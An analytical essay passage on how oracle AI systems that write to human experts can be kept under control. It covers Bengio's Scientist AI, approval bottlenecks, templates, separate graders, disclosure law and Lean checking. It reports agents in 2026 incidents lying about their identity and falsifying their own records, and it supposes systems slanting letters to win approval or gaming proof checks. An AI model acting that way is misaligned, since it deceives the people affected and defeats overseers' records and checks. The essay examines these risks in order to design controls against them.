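Bengio and colleagues consider several ways a Scientist AI might become an agent. If a question rests on a contradiction, its answer has no defined probability, so any answer satisfies the training objective and a hidden influence could determine which one the system gives. They propose that the system reject such questions. A theory might also fit the data while containing hidden goals. Ten extra bits of instructions would reduce the theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. They think this penalty makes the problem unlikely, but they want more research on it. If people ask for plans of action, the system may behave much like one trained to pursue rewards.

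Memory is the route to agency that matters most for expert contact. The Scientist AI starts afresh with each query, and its designers note that feeding its outputs and new observations back into later queries would help turn it into an agent. But an expert's reply is useless unless it goes back into the system. In the designers' research cycle, people carry out the experiments between rounds. If a program automatically returned each reply to the AI, asked it what to ask the expert next, and sent that question, the result would be Tallinn's loop with a human expert in it.

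The 2026 follow-up paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes that training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a cardiologist writes that the two drugs are safe together, the data records only that she wrote it. The system then estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and considers other explanations for her email, such as haste or a leading question. The system would therefore not treat one confident reply as an established fact.

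They give requirements for this sorting step but no finished algorithm. One objection is that most text consists of claims, so the system may never learn to judge truth outside mathematics and science. They answer that training must always include "X is true" among the possible explanations for someone claiming X. They accept that experiments are still needed to find out whether this works in other fields.

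Their training rule also doesn't prevent every kind of steering. In one of their toy examples, a quantity moves left or right at each step, partly in response to published predictions. The rule stops a predictor from driving the quantity to a chosen point on one side, but not from holding it at the midpoint.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes separate code that would do any searching or tool use the whole system needs, behind a guardrail. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI. The guardrail estimates how much releasing an output, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm, and blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold.

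Under this limit, withholding a letter counts as the cautious choice, but a patient may be harmed if nobody asks the cardiologist. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to separate analysis. Small risks also add up. If each letter independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, an oracle that sends a hundred a day has about a 31 per cent chance of causing such harm at least once in a year. The paper sets a second limit on total risk, but it has to assume that a guardrail checking one output at a time will stay within it.

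The Scientist AI is still mainly a theory, so nobody can yet test whether it would choose good questions for a cardiologist. As of 2025, researchers had tried its methods for generating theories only on small, specialised problems. LawZero has since obtained C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* said researchers were still building the system.

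### When approval becomes a formality

A system that ranks questions for people to send to experts is still an oracle, as long as people really choose which ones to send. The ranked list is its answer to the question "What should we ask?"

Suppose again that the hospital's oracle handles a thousand questions a day and proposes letters for a hundred of them, each 200 words long. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer needs 83 minutes just to read the letters. Comparing each one with the patient's record might take three minutes, or five hours for all of them. If the hospital allows only one hour a day for review, the reviewer will have to approve many letters unread, and the system will in effect decide who receives them.

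A 99 per cent approval rate could mean that the letters are good or that nobody reads them. The hospital could check whether reviewers are reading by planting faulty letters, some containing a patient's name and others signed by an invented physician, and counting how many the reviewers stop. If two of the hundred daily letters are faulty, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them let through 73 a year, while reviewers who catch 20 per cent let through 584.

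The hospital could instead limit the letters to what its reviewers can properly check, which is 20 a day at three minutes each. It loses less this way if the questions are ranked well, because the most valuable ones go first. But the argument for automating expert contact was strongest at high volume, where human approval works least well. A hospital that needs only a few letters a day can keep a true oracle and lose little, but one that wants a hundred has to either pay for five hours of checking or find a way to approve letters in advance.

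### Approving the experts and the questions in advance

A fixed panel lets the operator check qualifications, agree on fees and build a record of each expert's accuracy. It also protects people who never agreed to hear from the system. With eight experts and a hundred letters a day, each expert receives 12 or 13, which is about two hours' work at ten minutes a letter.

The main drawback is that the trial's author probably isn't on the panel, and may be the only person who knows when the participants took their drugs. A panel member could write to the author for the system, but that would take longer and use a second expert's time. The panel may also be less varied than it looks, for example if all eight specialists trained at the same hospital and tend to make the same mistakes. The system might also learn which member approves drafts most readily, so the operator should assign letters by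 subject or at random instead of letting the system choose.

Templates restrict what the system can write. With 16 templates and eight experts, it can send 16 × 8 = 128 different messages. Each message therefore carries seven bits of choice, equivalent to seven yes-or-no decisions (2⁷ = 128). If the system instead writes a 200-word email in free text, and only four words would make sense at each point, it can write 4²⁰⁰ different emails, or roughly 10¹²⁰, which is 400 bits of choice. A person could read all 128 template messages in an hour or two, but no one could read more than a tiny fraction of the possible emails.

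Seven bits are too few to spell out a patient's name or describe an attack on a database. But as with the low-bandwidth oracle, the limit applies only to individual messages. A system that sends a hundred letters a day has 700 bits of choice, more than the free-text email offered. The operator therefore has to limit the number of messages as well.

Useful templates also need blanks. If each template asks about two drugs, and the system can pick each drug from a list of 2,000, the number of possible messages rises from 128 to 512 million, or about 29 bits. Software can remove most of that freedom by filling in the drug names from the pharmacist's original question.

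Limiting the number of messages restricts how much the system can express, but not how much harm one message can do. If one of the 16 templates asks a handbook's editor when the correction will appear, the system can press for a correction by selecting that template. People should therefore check each template for leading questions before the system can use it. They need to do this only once, but far more carefully than anyone could check a hundred letters a day.

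Accuracy could fall considerably. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, the facts that mattered were specific to each case, such as the deadline for one vehicle. A list of 16 questions would cover few such facts. The AI could use one template to ask whether anything else would change the expert's advice, but to answer well, the expert would need details about the patient that the templates are meant to keep out. Templates work much better for requesting simple missing facts, such as doses and timing, than for requesting a verdict on a whole draft.

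### A different expert to grade the answer

If the expert who answers the oracle's letters also decides whether the oracle's final answer earns a reward, the oracle gains by winning that expert over. The operator can prevent this by giving the two jobs to different people. For example, one cardiologist could supply facts, and another, whom the oracle can't contact, could grade the finished answer without seeing the letters.

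In the earlier example, slanted letters raised the cardiologist's approval rate without improving the oracle's drafts. If a separate grader judges only the answers, the oracle gains nothing from the higher approval rate. Slanting the letters could even lower its score, because a misled cardiologist may supply worse facts.

Grading every answer would roughly double the experts' workload, while grading a random one in 20 would add about 5 per cent. The grading need not delay the pharmacist, because it can be done after the answer is sent.

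A persuasive answer may still mislead the grader directly, or the grader may share the first cardiologist's errors. The separation also doesn't help when a letter changes the facts, because an honest grader will mark a prediction correct even if the oracle made it come true.

### Names, records and caps

In several of the 2026 incidents, agents lied about who they were, so an operator can't rely on a system to identify itself. The mail software should add the identification to each letter, naming the hospital and a person who will deal with complaints. This works only if the system has no other way to send messages, and an agent that can browse freely can open its own account.

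Separate software should also keep the records, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own. A full record would include each letter, the name of whoever approved it, and the reply. It would help investigators trace a mistake but also collect patients' details in one place, where an intruder could find them.

Caps need to limit how many requests each expert receives, as well as how many each system sends. If each of the 50 hospitals in the earlier example let its oracle send the trial's researcher only one letter a day, the researcher could still receive 50 a day. A shared register in which experts set their own limits would solve this, but competing operators would all have to use it. Google's opt-out for businesses, for example, doesn't stop calls from other companies.

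Experts may be less likely to reply if an AI discloses that it wrote the letter. Suppose 60 per cent of specialists would answer a letter they believed came from a colleague, and 30 per cent would answer one openly written by an AI. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of getting a reply, the hospital would need to write to three specialists if they believed the sender was a colleague, and seven if they knew it was an AI. Nobody seems to have measured the real difference. If it is that large, disclosure will make the hospital reach a cap on contacts much sooner, and operators will be tempted to leave it out unless the law requires it.

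### What the law requires an AI to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

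The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the duty as covering systems placed on the market after 2 August, whereas the other alert describes no exception for older systems. According to both, providers have some extra time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

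If an oracle emails a cardiologist and reads her reply, it is probably interacting with her, so she should be told that she is dealing with an AI, which is less obvious to her than to someone who has opened a chatbot. But if the pharmacist sends the oracle's question from his own account, the oracle interacts only with him, and the duty to inform the cardiologist probably doesn't apply. The duty to mark AI-generated text could still apply, but only as far as is technically feasible, and the mark may not survive if the pharmacist rewrites the question. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) describes a further duty to disclose AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, which doesn't cover private letters.

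The provider has the duty to disclose, and a hospital can become a provider by putting its own name on a chatbot, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Enforcement depends on each member state having set up an enforcement authority. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, won't apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Article 50 supports only part of the fifth limit in the table, because it requires disclosure that the writer is an AI but doesn't limit how many experts the AI may contact.

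In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Callers generally need prior consent to use such a voice when calling a mobile or home phone. The restrictions mostly don't cover ordinary office lines, and they don't cover email. An oracle may therefore need a cardiologist's consent to call her mobile phone, but these rules don't require it even to disclose that it is an AI when it emails her.

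### Checks that need no expert

An oracle can avoid all these problems when a computer can check its answer. Mathematics is the clearest case. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A proof checker doesn't get tired or respond to flattery, and using one doesn't reveal a patient's name to an expert.

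On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Specialists can't review hundreds of research papers nearly that fast.

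Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. If each family has one main result, a computer had checked about 156 of them and some 216 still depended on human reviewers. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks a proof, but a human referee might easily miss it.

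Formally checking a proof can also take much less time than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, then 17 more to write it in Lean and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, a Romanian news report. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved but still wanted experts to examine the proof.

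That caution is reasonable even after a successful check. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one mathematicians intended. A system rewarded for passing the check might prove an easier statement that looks similar. Specialists also have to decide whether a result is new and important. With a formal proof, they can concentrate on the definitions and the theorem statement, which may fill one page instead of 40.

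They also need to know how the result was produced. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI consulted, had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The group has not endorsed the results.

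Much less of the pharmacist's question can be checked this way. Software can confirm that the oracle converted a dose correctly, that a quoted sentence appears in the handbook, and that the advice follows from the stated assumptions. Running these checks first would save the cardiologist from spending time on errors a machine can find. But no proof can supply a dose the trial never reported, or establish that its participants were similar enough to a patient with failing kidneys.
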